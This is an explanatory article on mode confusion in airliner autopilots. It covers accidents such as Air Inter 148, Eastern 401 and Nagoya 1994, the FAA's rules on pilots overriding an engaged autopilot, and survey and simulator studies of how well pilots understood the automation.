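# Mode Confusion in Automated Aircraft and the Design of Autopilot Disconnection Alarms

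## What are autopilot modes, and what is mode confusion?

An autopilot flies an aircraft without a pilot's hands on the controls. On a modern airliner it has many modes, such as holding an altitude, turning to a heading, following a radio beam down to a runway or descending at a fixed rate. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the pilots believe is active and the one that actually is. It can happen even when every part of the autopilot works as designed. Believing that the autopilot is flying when it has disconnected is a different mistake, and airliners have an alarm for it that combines a sound and a light.

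### The equipment and its controls

The autopilot, flight director and autothrust make up what the certification rules call the flight guidance system. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The flight director calculates the same pitch and roll but only displays them, usually as crossed bars on the pilot's main screen. A pilot who keeps the bars centred by hand flies the path that the autopilot would have flown. Autothrust sets engine power, either to hold a chosen speed or to give a fixed thrust such as idle. Alongside them, the flight management system stores the route with its planned altitudes and speeds, and supplies these as targets when the crew want the aircraft to follow the plan.

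*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reprints a NASA diagram in which the autopilot and the flight director are guided by the same set of modes. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and steers by the flight director therefore still needs to know which mode is active.

Pilots select modes on a panel just below the windscreen, called the mode control panel on Boeing aircraft and the flight control unit on the Airbus A320. Knobs set targets such as speed, heading or altitude, and pressing a button or pulling a knob engages the mode that uses them. The panel shows the pilot's selections, while the resulting modes appear on the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main display. Certification rules require some form of this annunciator. In the generic layout that Rosenkrans reprinted, the modes now in control are in green on the top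 line, with those waiting to take over in white beneath. On the A320, a white box surrounds a new mode for its first ten seconds.

### How modes change

An active mode is one that controls the aircraft now. An armed mode is one the crew have selected to take over when some condition holds, such as when the aircraft nears a chosen altitude. A transition is the change from one active mode to the next, and many happen without any crew action at that moment.

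An armed mode may also never take over. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, gave as a possible example the Korean Airlines Boeing 747 that Soviet fighters shot down in 1983. The crew may have forgotten to select the mode that would follow their track across the Pacific. Or they may have selected it correctly and assumed it had taken over, but it could do so only within 7.5 miles of the track, and the aircraft never came that close.

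A mode reversion happens when the automation switches to a mode that the crew did not select. Riley wrote that on some aircraft, losing the landing beam during an approach switches the system from approach mode to vertical speed mode at the same rate of descent. The designers wanted the aircraft to be in the right place when the signal came back. If it does not come back, the aircraft keeps descending until a pilot intervenes. Rosenkrans quoted a Boeing 737 captain who met wake turbulence in a turn in 2007. The flight director dropped out of the mode that would have stopped the turn at the assigned heading, neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft ended up about 70 degrees off course.

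Pilots can also change mode as a side effect of doing something else. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, flight level change mode levelled the aircraft at the selected altitude, but vertical speed mode did not. A pilot who adjusted the vertical speed to smooth the level-off switched to vertical speed mode and erased the altitude target. According to Riley, this caused a number of altitude overshoots when the MD-80 first entered service. Researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for transitions between vertical modes on the later MD-11, and found fewer than half of them in the pilots' training material.

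### One descent, mode by mode

Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992, went through four vertical modes during its descent, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 18,000 feet. The crew selected a mode called open descent, and the aircraft began descending at 18:07 UTC. In open descent, autothrust keeps the engines at idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of descent results from the idle thrust and the speed being held. Altitude capture was armed to take over near the altitude set on the panel. At 18:12:05, as the aircraft descended towards 5,000 feet at 4,800 feet per minute, altitude capture became active and began to level it off, and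 autothrust switched to holding a speed. Within about a minute and a half, the aircraft was level and altitude hold had replaced altitude capture. Neither pilot announced the new mode, although company rules required it.

Air traffic control then turned the flight back towards runway 05. The approach used a radio beacon for bearing and distance but had no beam to define the slope, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. At 18:19:39, 11.2 nautical miles from the beacon, the autopilot left altitude hold, almost certainly for vertical speed mode, in which it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The descent rate settled at 3,300 feet per minute, but the procedure called for about 800.

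An automatic mode reversion could have ended the descent in this mode. On the A320, when the speed exceeds the limit for the current flap setting by 4 knots, the system switches from vertical speed mode to open descent or open climb, depending on the altitude set on the panel. Here the threshold was 204 knots, but the captain saw the speed rising and extended the airbrakes at 192, so the aircraft stayed below it. Twenty-eight seconds later it hit La Bloss, a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

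### The same two digits

The A320 was the first aircraft to offer an automatic flight path angle mode, in which the pilot sets a slope in degrees. The same knob set either the angle or the vertical speed, and the same window displayed either value. A button some distance away, in the middle of the panel, switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a page in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) library of accident lessons, the window showed a descent at 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and one at 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Small letters beside the number, about a third of its height, named the unit. A few minutes before the descent, the captain had briefed the approach aloud and correctly converted the chart's 5.5 per cent slope into 3.3 degrees.

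The difference between the two settings follows from a short calculation:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(path angle)

At a ground speed of 150 knots, or about 15,190 feet per minute, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends at about 880 feet per minute (the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577). In vertical speed mode, the same digits give 3,300 feet per minute at any ground speed. At 150 knots, that is 3.75 times the rate on the 3.3-degree path, and it steepens the path to about 12 degrees. The Commission put the actual path at impact at approximately 11 degrees, with the aircraft flying faster than 150 knots.

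### How sure the investigators were

This explanation fits the numbers closely, but the Commission wrote that it could not identify any scenario with certainty, and it kept three hypotheses.

In one, the captain set 33 believing the autopilot was in flight path angle mode. He had either forgotten to press the switching button or had instead pressed an identical button, next to the knob, that changed the altitude display to metres. In another, he knew that vertical speed mode was active but dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about its unit. The Commission of Investigation rated both "quite probable". The remaining hypothesis was a technical fault in the switching button or in the transfer of the chosen value to the autopilot's computer. The Commission called that "not very probable" in its analysis and "very improbable" in its chapter of conclusions, *Direct Causes of the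 Accident* (1993).

They reached these ratings largely by elimination. A deliberate dive to get below cloud early would have broken the plan the captain had just briefed, the voice recording contained no mention of one, and both pilots knew there was high ground beneath them. A hasty twist of the knob could have produced 3,300, because one full turn in vertical speed mode is worth 3,200 feet per minute, but it would have had to stop by chance on exactly the digits of the briefed angle. In 1.4 million flying hours, A320 operators had found only one panel with a fault that corrupted the value, at Air Inter eight months after the accident. Reported incidents suggested that crews made mode selection errors and failed to notice them for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours.

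Later accounts are more definite than the investigation was. Rosenkrans, following a website on flight deck automation, quoted the sentence about the crew's mistaken belief as something the accident report "noted", but the Commission had written it as one hypothesis. Riley stated the wrong selection as fact, and the FAA called it "highly probable". The evidence for a human slip involving the two units is much stronger than the evidence for any one account of what the captain believed.

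Whichever hypothesis is right, neither pilot noticed that the aircraft was descending at four times the proper rate. The Commission blamed several factors without ranking them. The controller's radar guidance had left the aircraft to one side of the approach track, and both pilots were absorbed in getting back onto it while they configured the aircraft for landing. They talked little and skipped the checks of height against distance. They were also new to the A320; the captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not then require.

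The displays gave the pilots less help than one might expect. A pilot can read the annunciator's letters only when looking within about 2 degrees of them. Airbus taught pilots to check each selection on the main display, but the chosen vertical speed or angle did not appear there. The flight director's bars stayed centred throughout because the aircraft was following its active mode exactly. The vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before impact, but the captain, who looked at the airspeed on the same screen, did not react.

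The Commission of Investigation said it could not show that the layout had caused the error. But in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it asked for an unambiguous number on the panel and for the vertical target to appear on the main display. A320 panels have since shown "-3300" in full.

### Two questions, and three kinds of trouble

A crew supervising an autopilot must know whether it is flying the aircraft and what it is trying to do. The Commission concluded that the autopilot on flight 148 had stayed in control until at least the last second before impact, because the voice recorder had picked up no disconnection warning. The alarm was correctly silent, and if the mistaken-belief hypothesis is right, the pilots were wrong only about what the autopilot was doing.

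In 2007, a DC-9 captain reported a smaller event of the same kind to NASA's confidential reporting system. He said his first officer had accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe in cruise. The autopilot kept flying the aircraft, and the crew discovered the change when a separate altitude alert sounded 250 feet above their cruising altitude.

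Writers use three terms for such events, not always consistently. A mode error, in the stricter usage, is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the operator did not expect, whatever the reason. Riley uses "mode error" for the belief as well as the action. Rosenkrans quoted a definition of mode confusion from software researchers that also covers crews who know the mode but do not fully understand how the automation behaves in it. An MD-80 pilot who saw that vertical speed mode was active but still expected the aircraft to level off would be confused only under this wider definition.

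The hypotheses about flight 148 differ on whether there was mode confusion, a mode error, both or neither. If the captain forgot the switching button, he suffered mode confusion, which led him to make a mode error. If he dialled the briefed number mechanically while knowing that he was in vertical speed mode, he made a mode error without mode confusion. A dead button would have caused mode confusion without a slip by the crew, and a corrupted value would have caused neither confusion nor a slip.

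Nothing on the recording suggests that the automation surprised the crew of flight 148, who apparently thought until the end that the descent was normal. The captain had been surprised seven weeks earlier, on 4 December 1991, while flying another A320. As it levelled off from an open descent, its rate of descent grew to 5,000 feet per minute, and he overpowered the autopilot to stop it. Air Inter and the manufacturer investigated but could not explain the event, though they suggested a sudden change of wind or his use of the airbrakes. The Commission thought the event had probably deepened his doubts about his ability to fly the A320. On the flight to Lyon before the accident, he had invited another A320 captain to the flight deck to discuss it.

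## Which accidents showed that crews could lose track of who was flying?

The pilots of flight 148 knew that the autopilot was flying, but in several other accidents the crew were wrong about whether it was. Some believed that the autopilot was holding the aircraft level when it had stopped doing so. Others pushed on the controls as though they were flying manually, while the engaged autopilot counteracted their inputs.

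### Pan Am 115: a warning light turned down

On the night of 3 February 1959, a Pan American Boeing 707 was crossing the Atlantic from London to Gander, Newfoundland, with 129 people on board. The autopilot was holding it at 35,000 feet in smooth air. At about 21:50 the captain went back to the passenger cabin, leaving the copilot in the right seat. The flight recorder had run out of tape, so the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated US airline accidents, had to rely heavily on the crew's testimony for what happened next. *Case Study Pan Am 115*, by the aviation writer James Albright, reprints long passages of the Board's report.

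At about 22:00 the copilot used a knob on the autopilot to turn 20 degrees left. He watched for several seconds, saw that the autopilot was holding the new heading, and began working on a fuel and progress chart on a clipboard in his lap. He had his headset over both ears because he was waiting for a weather broadcast at 22:05. He told the Board that he did not look at the instrument panel during this time.

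He first noticed a buffet, then a rapid build-up of g-force. His panel lights went out. The captain's artificial horizon was still lit but had tumbled, so it was useless. He looked up and saw the stars moving quickly anticlockwise, which meant that the aircraft was spiralling down to the right and about to roll onto its back. He grabbed the control wheel and pressed the autopilot release button. According to the Board, the autopilot had disconnected before the spiral developed, and the aircraft had entered the spiral gradually.

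The captain struggled back to his seat and pulled the throttles to idle as the aircraft descended through 17,000 feet. He levelled the wings while the flight engineer cut the power to the stabilizer, the adjustable part of the tail, and wound it by hand away from its full nose-down position. The aircraft stopped descending at about 6,000 feet. It landed at Gander with extensive structural damage, and nobody died.

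The 707 had a flashing red light to warn the crew that the autopilot had disconnected. The Board reasoned that at night the crew should have seen it unless it had failed or its dimming cap had almost completely covered it. Investigators at Gander found the cap in the full dim position, which the Board thought was the probable explanation. A failed light was also a real possibility, because on the aircraft's previous flight the light had stayed dark when the autopilot disconnected. That crew found out only when the artificial horizon showed the right wing 20 degrees low, and they lost about 600 feet before they recovered. They tested the light immediately afterwards, and it still did not come on.

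The Board named the copilot's inattention as the probable cause and the dimmed light as a contributing factor. It also blamed the crew for not turning on the Mach trim, a system that counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to drop its nose at very high speed. It called the disconnection "involuntary" but did not explain it further. Boeing 707 autopilots had disconnected on several earlier flights without any mechanical failure, and had worked normally once the crews re-engaged them.

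Albright thinks the copilot knocked the autopilot off without noticing, and he traces the accident to a culture at Pan American that reduced copilots to reading checklists. He may be right about the airline, but the Board's report calls the copilot Captain Peters, so this copilot was hardly a cowed junior. Most of the facts fit a simpler explanation, that the copilot checked that the autopilot was holding the heading and then stopped checking. The only warning the Board discussed was a light, which a man looking at his lap could not see even if it was bright.

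### Eastern 401: the autopilot stayed on and let go of the altitude

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose landing gear failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they investigated. Both bulbs in the light had burned out. About six minutes after the captain ordered the autopilot on, the aircraft flew into the swamp. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later.

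The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) explains how the autopilot could have let this happen. The L-1011's autopilot could work at two levels. In a command mode, it flew the aircraft to headings, altitudes or radio beams that the crew had selected. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, it held the aircraft's current pitch and bank, and a pilot could change either with light pressure on the control wheel.

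Altitude hold could run at either level. It released if a pilot pushed or pulled on the control column with a force of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was engaged. The autopilot then went back to holding the nose at a constant pitch angle, whatever happened to the altitude. The lever that engaged the autopilot stayed where it was. The warning for losing a command mode, "CMD DISC", did not appear, because the autopilot was still engaged. The crew's only signs of the change were that the altitude light on the glareshield and the letters "ALT" on each pilot's annunciator panel went out.

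The flight recorder, a new digital type that yielded 62 parameters, let the NTSB reconstruct the last minutes closely.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:36:04 | The captain tells the first officer, who is flying, to engage the autopilot |
| 23:37:24 | A slight downward jolt of 0.04 g; the aircraft loses 100 feet before a nose-up input stops it |
| 23:39:32 | The first of several reductions in engine power |
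| 23:40:38 | The altitude chime sounds for half a second |
| About 23:41:40 | The controller, who has just seen 900 feet on his radar, asks how things are going |
| 23:42:05 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:12 | The aircraft hits the ground, two seconds after the radio altimeter begins to beep |

Altitude hold probably released at the moment of the jolt. At about that time, the captain was telling the second officer to go down to the electronics bay beneath the cockpit and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB suggested that the captain might have pressed on the control wheel as he turned to speak, but left this out of its findings and probable cause. Retellings often present it as fact. The recorded movements of the controls showed that the autopilot was in control wheel steering in pitch for the last 288 seconds, although some retellings say it had switched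 off and investigators found both its switches off in the wreckage.

#### What each pilot could see

The two pitch computers on this aircraft released altitude hold at different forces, 15 pounds for computer A on the captain's side and 20 for computer B on the first officer's. Lockheed had issued a bulletin five months earlier that would have set both to 15, but it was not mandatory.

This could mislead the crew. If autopilot A was engaged and the captain pressed on his wheel with a force between the two thresholds, his "ALT" would go out and the autopilot would stop holding the altitude. But the first officer's "ALT" would stay lit, along with the light on the glareshield, giving the pilot responsible for flying the aircraft a false indication that the autopilot was still holding the altitude.

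The NTSB judged that this mismatch was not critical. Pilots testified that a first officer would normally engage autopilot B, and with B engaged, any force strong enough to release altitude hold would have cleared the letters on both sides. The judgment is reasonable, but it depends on what first officers generally did, and the investigators could not determine which autopilot the crew of flight 401 had used.

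Even correct annunciators may not have helped. Soon after the jolt, the first officer selected a new heading, which required some attention to the autopilot panel, and the NTSB thought he should have been aware of the selected modes then. Nobody on the recording mentioned the altitude.

#### Why the aircraft kept sinking

The aircraft lost a little height after the jolt, then flew on for about two minutes before the final descent began. The immediate cause of that descent was a series of power reductions, along with slight nose-down control movements.

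In altitude hold, an autopilot responds to a loss of power by raising the nose, which keeps the aircraft at its altitude as it slows down. An autopilot holding only pitch does not make that correction, so the aircraft sinks. A pilot who believes altitude hold is active can therefore pull back the throttles to lose some speed, look only at the airspeed indicator, and start a descent without knowing it.

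The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had deliberately pulled the thrust levers back by hand. The aircraft was flying faster than the 160 to 170 knots the crew wanted. Power came off the three engines unevenly, and the autothrottle would have moved all three levers together through a single motor, so it was almost certainly not responsible. The pilots could also have bumped the levers while reaching for the faulty light, but the NTSB considered that less likely.

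#### The chime

The L-1011 had an altitude alert, separate from the autopilot's warnings. When the aircraft strayed 250 feet from the selected altitude, a chord sounded once for half a second and an amber light flashed continuously. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-73-11 thru 13* (1973), a letter to the FAA, pointed out that Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed the light below 2,500 feet above the ground. Flight 401 was at 2,000 feet, so the crew's only altitude warning was the half-second chord.

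The chime sounded while the captain and the first officer were discussing how they might have put the lens of the gear light back the wrong way. The speaker was at the station of the second officer, who was in the electronics bay. The NTSB's final report found that the crew did not hear the chime. Its evidence was that nobody mentioned it on the voice recording and nobody corrected the descent, but the pilots could equally have heard it without taking in what it meant. After the chime, the aircraft descended for another 94 seconds at an average of about 1,100 feet per minute.

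The controller's question was the last chance of outside help. He testified that he was sure the flight was safe, because his radar sometimes displayed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps. He was also handling five other flights, and the crew's reply gave him no reason to worry.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed the descent throughout, but the captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching them. The NTSB added that the crew did not know how little force on the wheel would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Other Eastern pilots did not know either. The company forbade them to fly in that mode, so they had little experience of it, even though the autopilot could enter it without their choosing it.

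A disconnection alarm could not have warned this crew, because nothing had disconnected. In a later Airbus A310 accident, only part of the autopilot disconnected. According to AeroInside's *Aeroflot A313 near Novosibirsk on Mar 23rd 1994*, a captain let his 16-year-old son sit in the left seat, and the boy inadvertently disconnected the autopilot's control of roll. The autopilot still controlled pitch and kept trying to hold the altitude, so for a time it was neither fully on nor fully off. The crew lost control, and all 75 people on board died.

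### How an autopilot can trim against the pilot

A pilot who pushes or pulls on the controls while the autopilot is still engaged faces a different danger, which comes from how the aircraft controls its pitch. Large airliners use two surfaces on the tail. The elevators are hinged flaps that follow the control column and move quickly. The horizontal stabilizer, the much larger surface in front of them, moves slowly. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer so that they do not have to hold a constant force on the column.

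An autopilot also trims the aircraft. When it detects that the elevators have to stay deflected to keep the aircraft on its target, it moves the stabilizer to take over the load. This works well as long as only the autopilot is moving the elevators.

Suppose the autopilot is commanding a climb and the pilot wants to descend. The pilot pushes the column forward, and the elevators move to bring the nose down. The autopilot, still commanding a climb, responds by moving the stabilizer in the nose-up direction. For a while the two surfaces roughly cancel out, and the aircraft may do what the pilot wants. But as long as the pilot keeps pushing, the stabilizer keeps moving towards its limit, and the pilot has to push harder and harder to balance it. If the pilot eases off, or the elevators run out of travel, the aircraft pitches up violently.

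Small aircraft have the same problem, although many use a tab on the elevator instead of an airliner's moving stabilizer. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, a study for the FAA, quoted a summary of the NTSB's view that in most cases the trim starts to move against a pilot who overpowers the autopilot for more than several seconds. They also retold the experience of a pilot named Wilson, whose Beech Queen Air pitched down while he was talking to his passenger. Both men pulled back, but the nose went down further. Wilson then saw the trim wheel running nose-down. Switching off the autopilot did not fix the problem, and they had to "unplug" it, in Wilson's words.

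As that case suggests, disconnecting the autopilot stops the trim from getting worse but does not correct it. The pilot of a Beechcraft Bonanza told controllers that he could not turn off his autopilot and was struggling with the aircraft, and 45 minutes later he crashed on the approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim at full nose-down, so he would have needed about 45 pounds of force to hold the aircraft level. Beringer and Harris thought that the pilot had probably disconnected the autopilot but had never corrected the trim or stopped the motor driving it. If so, he was still struggling against the trim after the autopilot was off.

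### Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was making an automatic approach to Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport with 109 people on board. At 1,550 feet, the controller told the crew to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) because another aircraft was on the runway. The pilots pressed the buttons on the thrust levers that select go-around mode, in which the autothrust adds power and the autopilot raises the nose to climb.

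After 41 seconds the captain thought the nose was too high. He pushed the column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot, but on the A310 in go-around mode he needed to press the disconnect button. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database run by the Flight Safety Foundation, the autopilot then moved the stabilizer in the opposite direction to the captain's elevator commands.

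The captain thought he had already disconnected the autopilot, but it stayed engaged until the aircraft reached the altitude the crew had set for the go-around. It then disconnected under the continued pressure on the column, and the pilots missed this as well, despite lights and sounds in the cockpit. The autopilot left the stabilizer trimmed nose-up with the engines at take-off power.

The aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, stalled and dived to below 1,500 feet. It climbed and stalled three more times in the next few minutes, reaching 7,355 feet at one point. The crew regained control only after they reduced power and unintentionally changed the trim, and they landed safely.

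German investigators found no technical fault and concluded that the pilots had not understood how the autopilot behaved in go-around mode. The captain had flown only 730 of his 6,399 hours on the A310 and the other 5,669 on the Ilyushin Il-18, a Soviet turboprop. But inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because the same push on the control column disconnected the autopilot in one mode and left it engaged in another.

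### Nagoya, 1994

Three years later, the same combination of go-around mode and automatic trim destroyed a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya, Japan. On 26 April 1994 the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. The account in the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, another of its accident lessons, sets out the sequence:

1. Thrust increased and the aircraft climbed above the glide path, the sloping line that leads down to the runway.
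2. The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down to it.
3. The crew engaged the autopilot while go-around mode was still active.
4. The autopilot drove the stabilizer towards its nose-up limit to make up for the first officer's pushing, and he kept pushing.
5. At about 510 feet the captain took over, with the aircraft now extremely out of trim.

The captain also pushed forward, but could not keep the nose down. The nose rose to about 52 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. *FAA issues revised autopilot standards*, an article in the trade magazine Aviation International News, attributed the stall to the combination of the mis-trimmed stabilizer, near-maximum thrust and retracted flaps. Adding power is the usual way to escape a low, slow approach, but on an aircraft with engines under its wings it also pushes the nose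 up, which made the situation worse.

Accounts differ on which pilot was pushing against the autopilot as it trimmed the aircraft nose-up. Beringer and Harris wrote that the autopilot was responding to the captain's continued attempts to force the nose down. In the FAA's sequence, the stabilizer had moved earlier, while the first officer was pushing. The FAA's version fits the mechanism better, since the aircraft was already badly out of trim when the captain took over. It also makes the captain's position harder, because he had to work out in seconds, close to the ground, why pushing the column forward was not lowering the nose.

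The first officer was trying to land while the active mode was commanding a climb, and he was flying by hand with the autopilot engaged. A disconnection alarm does not sound while the autopilot is engaged, and the silence could even have reassured a pilot who believed he had control.

Four months after the accident, the French aviation authority, which oversaw the design, ordered changes to the aircraft's flight manual and gave airlines 24 months to modify its flight control computers. The aim was to prevent a prolonged push or pull against an engaged autopilot from putting the aircraft abnormally out of trim.

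### The MD-11 and Falcon upsets

A pilot who applies force against the autopilot can hurt people even if he succeeds in taking control. On 13 July 1996, an American Airlines MD-11 was descending towards 24,000 feet near Westerly, Rhode Island. With about 1,000 feet to go, the captain began to worry that the aircraft would not level off, and told the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned a thumbwheel on the autopilot panel, but the captain decided this was not working. He took over, pulled back on the column and disconnected the autopilot.

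As AIN reported, the flight recorder showed an immediate jolt to 2.3 g, followed by several more oscillations. Four people in the cabin were injured. The jolt was probably so violent because of the order of the captain's actions. While the autopilot was engaged, it resisted his pull, so he would have had to pull harder than the aircraft alone required. When it disconnected, that extra force was suddenly unopposed. The captain knew that the autopilot was engaged and disconnected it, but he made the mistake of starting to fly manually before it had disconnected.

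The NTSB responded by recommending that certification standards should prevent upsets of this kind when a pilot moves the controls with the autopilot connected. Before the FAA acted, a Falcon 900B business jet belonging to the Greek government went out of control in flight in September 1999, killing seven passengers, including Greece's deputy foreign minister. Its pitch-feel system, which gives the pilot's controls their resistance, had failed. According to investigators, the upset began when the pilot pulled back on the yoke before disengaging the autopilot.

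Airlines teach that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly the aircraft at a time. AIN noted that in every case the NTSB and the FAA's human factors researchers studied, the pilots nevertheless grabbed the controls to override the autopilot. Pilots will presumably keep doing this, since it is the natural response to an aircraft going the wrong way. That is a reason to make the aircraft tolerate it, and the FAA took this approach.

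### The rules on override

The FAA's revised standards for autopilots on large aircraft took effect in May 2006 and brought US rules closer to those already in use in Europe. Section 25.1329(l) of the US airworthiness standards forbids an autopilot to create a potential hazard when the crew apply an override force to the flight controls. It does not specify how the designer must achieve this.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), which explains the rule, covers two kinds of design. In one, the autopilot disconnects when a pilot applies significant force to the controls. In the other, it stays engaged, and the manufacturer has to show that the result is safe. The guidance does not set a single figure for "significant", but a note gives 25 pounds, about 11 kilograms, as a force that has counted as significant on some aircraft types.

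The threshold has to guard against both of the errors in this history. If it is too low, a pilot can release the autopilot by leaning on the column while talking to someone, as the captain of Eastern 401 may have done. At 25 pounds, a push that would have released altitude hold on either of that aircraft's computers might not disconnect the autopilot. If the threshold is too high, a pilot who means to take over has to overpower the autopilot first, and the aircraft may jump when it disconnects. A disconnection on override also has to set off the alarm, so that an accidental push at least makes a noise. The L-1011's release of altitude hold did not set off the alarm.

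The guidance on trim addresses the failure at Moscow and Nagoya. While a pilot is overriding the autopilot, the automatic trim must not oppose the pilot in a way that makes the aircraft's motion hazardous. The FAA also expects manufacturers to test the pitch trim system during an override. A force threshold alone would not detect a pilot who pushes gently for a long time, staying under the limit while the stabilizer moves slowly towards its stop.

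Section 25.1329 is binding, but the guidance describes one acceptable way of meeting it, and the FAA will consider others. The guidance was written for newly certified aircraft. Older types kept their original override behaviour unless a regulator ordered a change, as the French authority did after Nagoya, so for years afterwards the effect of pushing on the column still depended on the aircraft.

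## What did studies of working pilots find about mode confusion?

From the mid-1980s, researchers studied airline pilots directly by sending out questionnaires, watching crews in training and in flight, and testing pilots in simulators. Accident reports cannot show how often ordinary crews lose track of the automation, because investigators see only the flights that go wrong. Most of these studies concerned "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight data on screens and have a flight management system.

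### Most pilots said the automation still surprised them

Earl Wiener surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots for NASA in 1986 and 1987. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reproduced two of his results. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener wrote that pilots in glass cockpits most often asked three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

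Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They surveyed 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Of those, 67% agreed that the automation surprised them, and 45% that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods thought their figures basically replicated Wiener's, although their figure for modes and features was more than twice as high as his.

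Of pilots with under 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% said the automation still surprised them, compared with about a third of those with more hours. Having flown another glass cockpit also seemed to help. Among pilots with that background, 11% said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of those without it. But only 19 pilots had that background, so the 11% represents two people.

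*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) describes another survey, of 1,268 pilots, by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation (BASI). According to the paper, 61% agreed that the automation still took them by surprise, a figure that writers on mode confusion cite, and 73% said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode. The paper dates the survey to 1999, the year the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted it.

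The original is BASI's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). BASI distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got a quarter of them back. Of the pilots who replied, 1,047 flew Boeings and 191 flew Airbuses. BASI left second officers and McDonnell Douglas pilots out of its analysis of the agree-or-disagree statements because it had too few of them, so the 61% is a share of fewer than 1,180 pilots.

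These surveys show that surprise was widespread, but not how often it happened or how dangerous it was. A pilot who remembered one odd event could agree with the statement. Most pilots who received a form did not return it, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

Joshi and colleagues cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found 184 mode awareness incidents in NASA's confidential reporting system, but this count does not give a rate because pilots choose whether to report. From such reports, the investigators of flight 148 estimated that unnoticed mode errors occurred on the A320 about once in 100,000 flying hours. Few pilots fly that much in a career, yet 73% of BASI's respondents said they had selected a wrong mode. Both figures could be right if pilots catch most of these errors within seconds and report very few of them.

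### What surprised them

Sarter and Woods also asked the 737-300 pilots to describe each surprise in detail, along with the modes they did not understand. They sorted the answers into categories.

| Problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation modes | 63 |
| Entries that the flight management system rejected | 54 |
| Mode changes that the pilots had not commanded | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
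| Odd or abrupt flight director commands | 11 |
| Losing track of the active targets | 10 |
| Too many ways to do the same task | 10 |
| Entries that did not carry over to related pages | 9 |
| Effects of partial failures | 3 |

In the vertical navigation modes, the aircraft follows altitudes and speeds stored in the flight management system. In 25 reports, pilots said they did not understand how the computer calculated its path, so they could not always anticipate what it would do.

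One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude stored in the system. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, although the autopilot, the autothrottle and vertical navigation were all engaged. By the time the pilots worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they then started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. This triggered an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

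Most reports of uncommanded changes involved a mode reversion much like the A320's, from vertical speed mode to level change mode. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply.

Some rows in the table are not about modes. The 54 rejected entries occurred because the airline was using three versions of the software, which required different formats for the same data. The "Invalid Entry" message did not help the pilots find the right format.

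Sarter and Woods then observed ten crews converting to the 737-300 over 15 training sessions. Most crews learned the basic operations within the first three sessions. Their later mistakes and questions concerned how the modes worked and affected each other. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did in a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one, which psychologists call inert knowledge. Crews late in training had the same difficulties as the airline pilots in the survey, which suggests that flying the aircraft every week does not always resolve them.

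### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Pilots cannot report misunderstandings they have never discovered, so Sarter and Woods built the problems from their survey into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots each flew it in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions when the workload was low.

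Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but several less routine events caused much more difficulty.

#### Aborting a take-off

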